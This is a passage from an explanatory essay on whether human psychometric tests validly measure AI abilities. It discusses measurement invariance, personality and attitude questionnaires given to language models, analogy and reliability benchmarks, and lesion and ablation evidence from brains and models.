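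The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models because all of them work under the same rules, but those rules can affect models unequally. Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with the Provider Adapter, a gain of 48 points, while GPT-6.2 Astra gains 30. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning probably loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. Fable 5.2's lead in the Standard harness may partly reflect better note-taking.

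Cost also matters, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra matched people in the number of actions it took, but its 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to less than $21 per game.

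ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, because each version of its test targets something that people can do and current AI can't. Once AI catches up, the foundation looks for another gap. Failing such a test is good evidence that a system lacks some part of human ability, but passing shows only that AI has closed that gap. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. If most people also find that hard, a low score will not distinguish AI from ordinary human intelligence the way scores on the first three tests did.

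## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

GPT-5 sorted cards about as well as people did, and GPT-6 Astra finished most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical human tester. Equal scores indicate equal ability only if a test has measurement invariance, meaning it relates to the ability in the same way in people and machines. Psychologists check this when they use a test developed for one group of people with another, and their measurement model shows how invariance can fail when an AI takes the test.

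### Equal scores from unequal abilities

The model treats a score as a sum:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the score to expect at an ability of zero, which here means the human average. The loading is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. A test is invariant across two populations if both numbers match. (The strictest definition also requires the errors to be spread in the same way.)

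Suppose a reasoning test has a loading of 5 for both people and AI models. The intercept is 10 for people but 20 for models, because they trained on similar questions. A person with an ability of 2 should score 10 + 5 × 2 = 20. A model with an ability of 0 should score 20 + 5 × 0 = 20. Anyone using the human norms to interpret the model's score would wrongly conclude that its ability is 2.

Unequal loadings distort comparisons in a different way. If the loading is 5 for people but 2 for models, a new model that scores 6 points higher than the old one has gained 3 units of ability. Using the human loading, it would seem to have gained only 1.2 units.

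*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) therefore requires matching intercepts as well as loadings before researchers compare the average scores of people and models. To check, researchers fit the equation to a sample from each population and test whether the intercepts and loadings differ by more than chance would explain.

This check can miss score gains that come from practice, which matters for AI. If four tests had the same loading and intercept, and practice raised models' scores by 10 points on just one, that test would stand out from the others. But if practice raised all four scores by 10 points, the models would look exactly like people whose ability was 2 units higher, and researchers could not tell the difference from the scores alone. They would need other evidence, such as new questions or a record of what the models trained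 on.

### Personality questionnaires

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a human test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The paper argues that designers calibrate a test on a particular population, and that reading a model's score as a human trait is an "ontological error" unless somebody has validated the test again for models.

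Sühr and colleagues use the example of a statement from a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, with a setting that lets its answers vary, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6% of the variance.

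This evidence is weaker than it looks because all hundred sets of answers came from one model. If GPT-4 had a stable personality, that personality would have been the same in every run, and the differences between runs would have been measurement error. Giving the questionnaire to one person a hundred times would probably not reproduce the factor loadings found in human samples either. The paper acknowledges that treating a model as a population is disputable.

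An earlier study by four of the same researchers, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), has a more convincing result. It compared answers to opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to both gets a 4 for extraversion from the first and, because the scale is reversed, a 2 from the second. The difference between the average scores from the two kinds of statement across the questionnaire measures a tendency to agree with anything. Among 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online, this difference was close to zero on average. It was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, far outside the normal human range. For GPT-4 it was 0.6, which was higher than for 89% of people but could still be a chance result.

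A model that agrees with everything can easily pass for human if researchers look only at averages. Agreeing scores 4 on a normal item and 2 on a reverse-scored one, which averages to 3, the middle of the scale. Human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. The 2026 paper argues that models therefore had no real chance of failing many of the published comparisons.

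In a second experiment, the 2023 study had the models answer a newer questionnaire while playing different characters, and collected 100 completed questionnaires for each set-up. No model's answers sorted neatly into five traits the way human answers do, although GPT-4's partly separated statements from their opposites. The character descriptions may partly explain this, since one like "I love to hike" gives a model little information about how tidy the character is.

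### Stated attitudes and behaviour

Another way to check a test is to compare a model's scores with its behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, five times each. They also gave the models everyday tasks in which the same attitudes might appear. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to a new city, and advised on moral dilemmas.

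The questionnaires did reasonably well by some of the usual standards. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as 150 human participants. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, much as theory predicts, although with only 17 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.8. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more than rewording did. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

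The scores were a poor guide to behaviour. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to behave worse, and for moral values the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and community in reference letters for women, which can hurt a candidate for a managerial job. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training while a request for a letter does not. Safety training could also explain why sexism and racism scores rise and fall together, since developers try to reduce both.

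These studies are about personality and attitudes, and only some of their findings apply to tests of ability. A questionnaire has no right answers, so a model can describe itself as fair-minded even if it doesn't act that way. Describing itself as good at puzzles won't help it solve a matrix puzzle, so the gap between what models say about themselves and what they do isn't evidence that ability tests fail. The same gap is a problem for the few parts of ability batteries that rely on self-description, such as the questionnaire in AwarenessBench.

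The effect of answer order is more relevant to ability tests, because many of them are multiple-choice. Like other tests, an ability test can look consistent, correlate with other tests as expected, and still measure the wrong thing. The usual concern is that scores reflect practice on similar questions or trouble reading the material. CogBattery provides the closest evidence on whether abilities group together in models as they do in people, but its results were inconclusive.

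### What counts as a population of models

Checking invariance requires a sample of people and a sample of models, and researchers disagree about what the sample of models should contain. Some run one model many times, and others have one model play many characters. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual, but they left out factor analysis because they could not say what a proper sample of such individuals would be.

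The choice of test-takers should depend on what the test is for. Separate models are the natural choice for an ability test, which is supposed to detect differences in ability and so needs test-takers whose abilities differ. Repeated runs of one model don't provide those differences, though they do show how reliable its score is. Having one model play different characters mostly measures how well it can act, and a model told to play a weak student may get questions wrong that it could answer.

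However, few models are independent of each other, since many of the thousands on public leaderboards derive from a few originals. Factor analysis usually needs hundreds of independent cases, but companies have probably trained only dozens of models from scratch that are capable enough to compare with people. The population of models also changes every few months, so an intercept estimated from 2024 models may be wrong for 2026 models.

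Researchers also cannot assume that a test measures the same thing in every model. The exam benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a gain in law accuracy raises the overall average nearly six times as much as an equal gain in chemistry. If a company raised a model's average by training it further on legal texts, few people would say that the model had become more intelligent in general.

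### Controls from research on animals and infants

Experimental psychology also offers ways to find out why a subject gave the right answer, and these work on a single subject. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued for them in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and in a write-up of the talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Psychologists who study animals and babies can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, and they can't assume that the subjects think like adults. Mitchell argues that AI researchers are in the same position but rarely take the same precautions.

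The classic warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine, partly because it could perform without its trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping. The investigators had ruled out a trick by the trainer but had not thought of cues that any questioner might give by accident.

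Rival explanations can take years to sort out. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. A second team noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top only when it had been helped. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original study's lead researcher replied in 2015 that changes to the puppets had made the climber's goal harder to recognize. A replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell uses the story as an example of normal criticism in developmental psychology, and complains that AI conferences dismiss such work as incremental.

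Another precaution is to vary the questions in ways that shouldn't make them harder. In one case that Lin cites, GPT-4 did well on stories that test whether a reader can keep track of a character's false belief. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% in a variation that placed an object on a box instead of in it. A reader following the story would notice that the character could now see the object. GPT-4 is an old model, but its score on the original stories alone would not have revealed the problem.

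Psychologists also distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance on a particular task. Babies under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements. A test score can therefore underestimate an ability as well as overestimate it.

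Mitchell's group found both errors when it tested o3, Claude and Gemini on ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles in the style of ARC. The models had to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours in the text version, which are irrelevant to the puzzle. When the puzzles came as pictures, the models sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong because they misjudged its size.

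The rule a model states doesn't prove how it reached its answer. But Mitchell's group found that the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced, even when the grids were wrong, which makes the rules more believable. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026) reported that Mitchell still thought researchers lacked adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

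### The dispute over analogies

The debate over whether language models can reason by analogy has gone through several rounds of this kind. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023) compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy problem, including a text version of matrix puzzles. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, with no training on the tasks. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

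Some of the problems used strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? The usual answer is *pqrt*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. But text on the internet is full of letters in alphabetical order, so a model might get this right by continuing a familiar sequence.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested that explanation by changing the alphabet. Suppose a problem gives the alphabet as *m, q, a, t, z* and changes *mqa* to *mqt*. Then *qat* should change to *qaz*, because *z* follows *t*. A solver who still uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *qau*. Anyone who has grasped the relation should be able to solve the problem with either alphabet.

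*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that Lewis and Mitchell gave such problems to 136 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People did about as well as they had with the normal alphabet, and the models did much worse. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar result with grids of digits. Moving the blank cell from the bottom right corner had little effect on people's performance but a clear effect on the models'.

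Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models could solve the altered problems too. When they let a model write and run code to count positions in the new alphabet, its performance improved. On this view, the model had understood the analogy, and its errors without code came from counting, much as the errors of Piaget's babies may have come from searching.

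The reply is plausible and fits the pattern of a performance problem. The original claim still doesn't fully hold, because a model that needs a program to find the next letter is less like a person than GPT-3 first seemed. The human results are also weaker than they first appeared. In the later study by Webb and colleagues, people averaged only 51.5% on a harder version with letters two places apart.

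In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five newer models, with 600 problems at each level of difficulty:

| Model | Adjacent letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
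| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People (earlier study) | – | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human average and GPT-5.4 hardly made a mistake, so language models in general can cope with a changed alphabet. The weaker models did much worse on some kinds of problem than on others. Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.7% overall, but only 3% when the letters were two places apart and it had to find and correct one that broke the sequence.

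Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, taken from the earlier study. That alphabet was new to GPT-4, but the training data of models from 2026 could have included it. If GLM-5.3 was trained on it, that didn't help much. Using a new alphabet for every problem would be an easy way to rule out prior exposure. The test also provides little evidence about other kinds of analogy, such as recognizing that two stories have the same plot.

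### Easy questions asked many times

Most benchmarks test a model on each question once or a few times and report the average. A person who can do simple addition will nearly always get it right, so one test is usually enough to establish the ability. But a model can answer an easy question correctly and then get it wrong the next time, or fail a close variant. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how often this happens.

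The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The other questions in a family change details such as names, colours or layout but keep the task the same. Each model answers every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 attempts in total.

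Suppose a model attempts each of the four questions in a family six times. It gets three of them right every time and the fourth right five times. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts at the fourth question, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the family's strict score is 5/15, or 33%.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts |
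|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues' name for the shortfall, a "reliability gap", is misleading for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, because its answers hardly varied. It would get all four attempts at a question right 97.5% of the time and all four wrong about 2% of the time. It almost always fails a small number of questions, which are spread across different families. For the average model, about half of the shortfall comes from questions it always fails and half from inconsistency.

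The failures rarely look like a missing ability. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had them on just one of the four questions. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers. Something about that question's picture or wording causes the errors, and a benchmark with one question per task could easily have missed the problem or mistaken it for a general weakness.

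Extra reasoning time helps with some failures and not others. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55% at low reasoning effort to 98% at high effort on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. Much of the trouble with the symbolic tasks was evidently due to performance rather than competence, while the visual errors seem to come from how the model processes the images.

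The exam also provides some of the best evidence on invariance, though it wasn't designed to. If all the questions measured one ability, and measured it the same way in people and models, the kinds of question that people find easy should also be easy for models. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning (76 to 77%) and best on vision (84%). Models scored 98% on mathematics and 83% on vision. In the measurement model, the difference between human and model intercepts varies with the kind of question, so the same total score would mean different things for a person and a model.

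Part of this reversal comes from how the team chose the questions. At least one of the models used in writing the exam had to get each question wrong, which favours the kinds of question that are hard for models. The human figures also cover 315 candidate questions, while the figures for the 18 models cover only the 136 that passed checking. But the five models used in writing the exam showed the same order across all 315.

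A bigger gap is that nobody measured how consistent people are. Four people each answered the first question in every family once, and on the final set they were right 90.8% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a person would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably much higher, because people's mistakes cluster on certain questions. The exam therefore shows that models fail easy questions, but not that they do so more often than people.

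### When a shared task is still needed

Researchers have a good reason to keep using human tests despite calls for AI-specific ones. Any test for AGI has to compare AI with people, so it needs tasks that both can attempt. A test built only around differences between models couldn't show whether any of them had reached the human range. Sühr and colleagues (2026) accept that comparing people and models on human tests can reveal something about what models can do, but they object to treating the score as a measure of the same trait in both.

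The task given to both people and models doesn't have to be an existing psychological test. *Humanity's First Exam* gave people questions that its team had written to expose models' weaknesses. The ARC games were new to both groups. Tests like these avoid the worst of the practice problem, but researchers still need evidence of what the tests measure.

Lin argues that the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort survey answers needs to show only that it sorts them accurately. To claim that a model has good working memory, the researcher has to adapt the test, remove wording that makes sense only for humans, check that the results hold when the questions are rephrased, and give evidence of construct validity. Comparing the model's score with human scores also requires measurement invariance. By this standard, it is safe to say that a model solved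 80% of the patterns, but almost never safe to say that it reasons better than 95% of adults.

Researchers can also run checks on machines that psychologists can't run on people. The 2026 paper points out that researchers can control what a model has learned before a test, for example by giving all the models the same practice. They could also train two copies of one model, let only one practise on questions like those in the test, and compare their scores. In the example with intercepts of 10 and 20, the copy that had practised would score 10 points higher despite having the same ability. The comparison would therefore measure the shift that an analysis of scores can miss. Outside researchers can do this with open-weight models, but only the companies can do it with the leading commercial models.

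## What brain research adds

A test score doesn't show how a system arrived at its answers, and a general factor could come from one mechanism or from many. Brain researchers have tried to address this problem in people by recording which regions become active during a test and by finding out which abilities people lose after an injury. AI researchers can use both methods. They can also switch off any part of a model, measure which abilities it loses, and switch the part back on.

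### Three accounts of intelligence in the brain

In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 imaging studies and proposed parieto-frontal integration theory, named after the parietal lobe, near the top rear of the head, and the frontal lobe, behind the forehead. *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain* describes the stages. When someone solves a matrix puzzle, for example, regions at the back and sides of the brain first process the shapes. The parietal lobe then extracts the important information, and the frontal lobe works out a solution. Another region, the anterior cingulate, may then select the response. According to *The Brain as a Distributed Intelligent Processing System*, the theory also includes the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects distant regions. In this theory, differences in intelligence between people come from differences in the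 whole network.

The neuroscientist John Duncan gives the main role to a smaller set of mostly frontal and parietal regions, the multiple-demand network. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* notes that this network becomes active in many kinds of tests, those of working memory, holding back a response and switching attention among others. Its activity rises as a task gets harder, whether the task involves words, numbers or positions in space.

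Duncan's theory also explains why patients with frontal lobe damage often keep a normal IQ. As *Binet's Error* recounts, this was an old puzzle because scientists had often considered the frontal lobes the seat of intelligence. Duncan argues that IQ tests also measure crystallized intelligence, while the frontal regions mainly serve fluid intelligence. Such patients may instead show goal neglect, in which they understand and remember an instruction but fail to act on it.

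Aron Barbey's network neuroscience theory, one of the rival theories listed in *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs*, attributes g to the organization of the whole brain rather than to any particular region, and especially to how flexibly the brain's networks reconfigure themselves. Some imaging evidence is consistent with this view. *Functional brain networks related to individual differences in human intelligence at rest* linked intelligence to fronto-parietal regions and the default-mode network, which is most active when people aren't working on a task. The paper suggested that Jung and Haier's theory may need extending.

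Imaging can't show which account is right, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) gives language as an example. Scans often show activity on both sides of the brain, but the damage that impairs speech and comprehension is usually on the left.

### Evidence from brain damage

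In 2010 a team that included Duncan reported that, among 80 patients with damage to a limited part of the brain, only damage to multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence. But language regions lie beside multiple-demand regions in the frontal lobe, so lost language might have caused some of the decline. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues went back to the same patients to separate the effects of damage to the two systems in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*.

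The researchers first mapped each network in healthy volunteers. For the multiple-demand network, 63 people remembered either four or eight positions in a grid. For the language network, 220 people read sentences and lists of made-up words. The researchers then weighted each damaged point in a patient's brain by the share of volunteers in whom that point belonged to the network. If a patient had lost 10 cubic centimetres of tissue that belonged to the multiple-demand network in 30% of volunteers, the damage counted as 3 cubic centimetres.

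Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries. Woolgar and colleagues therefore estimated each patient's earlier fluid intelligence from age and a word-reading test, using a formula based on 33 healthy people, and compared the estimate with current scores on two sets of puzzles. They also had patients list as many words as they could beginning with F, A and S, and adjusted these scores for fluid intelligence. The table shows the correlations with the amount of damage:

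| | Change in fluid intelligence | Producing words |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the multiple-demand network | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Damage to the language network | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, because each kind of damage goes with one loss but not the other. It rules out the explanation that larger injuries simply make people worse at everything.

The effect is modest, however. At a correlation of −0.30, multiple-demand damage accounts for about 9% of the variation in loss, and with 80 patients the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.49 to −0.09. The team also excluded patients with obvious aphasia (loss of language after brain damage), which made any effect of severe language damage on reasoning harder to detect.

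Cipolotti and colleagues gave 12 matrix puzzles to a larger sample of 227 patients and 165 healthy people, and found no significant effect of damage to the multiple-demand network. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, those with left frontal damage 7.7, and those with right frontal damage 6.5. The near-normal scores after damage outside the frontal lobes also fit poorly with parieto-frontal integration theory, and the study found only a weak contribution from the parietal lobe.

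These results conflict with Woolgar's less than they seem to. Only 23 of the 176 patients with brain scans had no damage to the multiple-demand network, which is a small comparison group. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the share of each injury that fell inside the network, while Woolgar and colleagues measured the volume of damage inside it. By share, a tiny injury entirely inside the network scores 100%, while a huge one that lies half outside it scores 50%, even though it destroys far more of the network.

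*Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* reports yet another result, from Barbey's team, which studied 182 patients and linked intelligence mainly to regions on the left side of the brain and the fibres that connect them. The choice of test probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. Cipolotti and colleagues point out that many earlier studies used the Wechsler scales, parts of which depend on vocabulary and knowledge.

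Neuroscience therefore hasn't identified a source of g. The multiple-demand network is a good candidate for an important part of fluid intelligence, but it consists of many regions and serves attention, working memory and control. That fits a single cause of g no better than it fits process overlap theory, which holds that many tests depend on the same executive processes.

### Language and reasoning as separate abilities

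The separation of language from reasoning is better established. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of aphasia in which patients with damage confined to the language areas had serious trouble with language but could still largely do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people believed.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, applies this finding to AI. It distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language for purposes such as reasoning. It defines formal competence as the computations that take place in the human language network. A model that writes "three boxes of five kilos each weigh twelve kilos together" shows formal competence but makes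 a functional error. Tests should score the two separately because fluent writing is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared language models with brain recordings. They found that the human language network is better modeled by formal aspects of language than by functional ones, which supports distinguishing the two.

But the two abilities may be less separate in a language model than in an adult. People learn about objects and other people partly by seeing and handling things, while a language model learns most of what it knows from text. Evidence from aphasia is a good reason to test the abilities separately, but only research on language models can show whether the two depend on separate parts of the model.

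### Disabling parts of a language model

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for such parts with a localizer, a method from neuroscience. To find the language network in the brain, researchers compare a volunteer's brain activity while reading sentences with their activity while reading lists of made-up words. The team gave models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, then recorded the activity of each unit, which is one of the numbers that a layer of the model passes on. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units. The team counted the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words as the language units.

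The researchers then set those units to zero, and Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". When they zeroed the same number of random units instead, it finished the sentence normally. Across ten models, zeroing 0.125% of units, chosen for their response to language, lowered language test scores by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

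The same approach worked less well for reasoning. The team looked for a counterpart of the brain's multiple-demand network by comparing the models' activity during hard and easy arithmetic. Only three of ten models lost more accuracy on difficult mathematics when the parts identified this way were damaged than when random parts were. A localizer for theory of mind, based on stories about false beliefs, worked in four. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might behave differently.

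A follow-up study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the units that the localizers had picked did no more harm than disabling random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, disabling the least active units did more harm. Disabling the units from the arithmetic localizer also hurt performance on theory-of-mind tests more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did.

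Even the results for language are open to doubt. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, objects that setting a unit to zero can push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Some units have unusually large values, and setting them to zero may break the model whatever they normally do. If a model loses its language ability when a unit is set to zero, that doesn't by itself show that the unit is specific to language.

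Results also depend on how researchers select the units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specialized for Chinese or English in 17 models. It selected units in two ways, by how strongly they fire and by how much they affect the model's predictions. The two methods can pick different units, because a unit may fire strongly without affecting the predictions. Most models had some language-specific structure, but which language it favoured, and how clearly, depended on the method.

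Some studies find that different tasks use the same parts of a model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) disabled theory-of-mind units in 20 models and found that the models also got worse at pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Because these two abilities are closely related, this is evidence of a shared social mechanism, not a general one.

### A map of 46 tasks

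Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, dealt with both problems, of how to choose units and how to disable them. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with *are*, and "The key on the table" with *is*. For each neuron (a unit inside a layer), they estimated:

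importance = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect of that activity on the answer

If a neuron's activity is 2.0 after *keys* and 0.5 after *key*, and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the model's preference for *are*, the neuron's importance is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron with the same difference in activity but no effect on the choice of verb has an importance of zero.

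Han and colleagues listed the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. For two tasks from the same domain, 12.9% of the neurons on either list were on both, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. They then disabled each task's neurons while the model worked on every other task. Instead of setting the neurons to zero, they gave them the activity they would have had on the alternative version of the problem, which keeps the values in a normal range. The average losses of accuracy were:

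| Neurons disabled | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that language and reasoning are separable in language models, as they are in people. Models with disabled language neurons made grammatical errors but could still largely reason. But in the earlier experiments with zeroed units, damaging a model's language ability left it unable to do any task given in words.

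Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary and format, which could make the neurons they use overlap even without shared reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for instance, used the same layout with two worked examples. Han and colleagues ran controls for similarity of meaning. They also tested GPT-2, an old model that represents word meanings but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though shared formats may have contributed.

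### Probes for metacognition

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal states without disabling any part of it. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for six states they call metacognitive, including the model's assessment of its own ability, of risk, and of whether it is being tested. They put different introductions before the same question, for example telling the model that it was a mathematical expert or a small model that often makes mistakes. They then tested whether a probe, a simple statistical classifier, could identify the introduction from the model's internal activity.

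Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes averaged 63% on the smallest Qwen model, 85% on one with 14 billion parameters, and nearly 100% on two larger ones. They averaged 74% on Llama 4 Scout, a large model from Meta.

High accuracy here is weak evidence of metacognition, because the introductions contain different words. In one of the larger models, the probe for how much effort to make was perfectly accurate after the first layer, before the model could have done much reasoning. Li and colleagues reply that the probes still worked on an unfamiliar set of questions, with an average accuracy of 81% in the Qwen models. But those questions used the same introductions, so a probe that only detected those phrases could also have passed.

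The team also changed the models' internal activity along the directions the probes had found. Strengthening the "expert" direction raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 25% to 44%. Steering a larger model along the effort direction shortened its answers by 28% and raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%. These effects suggest that some of the directions influence how a model works. However, all four accuracy figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of 16, the number of questions in another of the team's experiments, so the gains may amount to three extra correct answers for the first model and one for the second.

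The researchers could easily read whether the larger models were writing for an expert or a child, but changing this state by itself had little effect. A model can thus contain information without using it.

None of these probes tested whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the weakness Cacioli's battery found. A more useful probe would try to predict the model's errors from its internal activity. There is some reason to expect this to work, because in CogBattery, models' answer probabilities reflected their errors better than their stated confidence did.

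### Whether internal evidence can reveal a shared mechanism

The map of 46 tasks is evidence against a single mechanism being mainly responsible for performance in all four domains. There could still be a strong general factor across models, because more training could improve separate sets of neurons together.

It doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, though, because the method would miss one that works the same way on both versions of a problem. For instance, a part of the model that holds the instructions may be equally active whether the sum is 86 + 15 or 86 + 16. Because its activity wouldn't differ, the method would give it an importance of zero, even if the model couldn't do arithmetic without it.

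The overlap between domains is small, but it is much larger than chance would produce. In a model with 2 million neurons, each task's list would contain 2,000 neurons. An overlap of 3.0% means two lists share about 117, while two random lists would share about two. Some of the shared neurons might belong to a general reasoning mechanism, or they might do something every task needs, such as putting an answer in the right form.

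Han and colleagues match formal reasoning to the human multiple-demand network. But that network responds to hard tasks of every kind, whereas disabling the formal reasoning neurons lowered the models' performance on tasks in other domains by only 3.0%. These neurons seem more specialized for mathematics, logic and code. The models may have no counterpart of the multiple-demand network, or these short tasks may have been too easy to need one.

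A better search would compare hard and easy problems in all four domains and select neurons by their effect on the answers. If disabling those neurons harmed performance on hard problems in every domain but not on easy ones, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism, which test scores alone could not provide. To explain the general factor as well, researchers would have to show that models with a better version of the mechanism score higher in all four domains.

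### Reaching the same ability by another route

A model could be generally intelligent even if a search of this kind found nothing like the multiple-demand network. In Marr's terms, two systems can compute the same thing by different steps. For example, Han and colleagues note that some people process language mainly on the right side of the brain with no apparent disadvantage, and that children who lose a whole hemisphere to surgery for epilepsy can develop close to normal abilities. It would be unreasonable to require a machine to have a typical feature of the human brain that some people do without.

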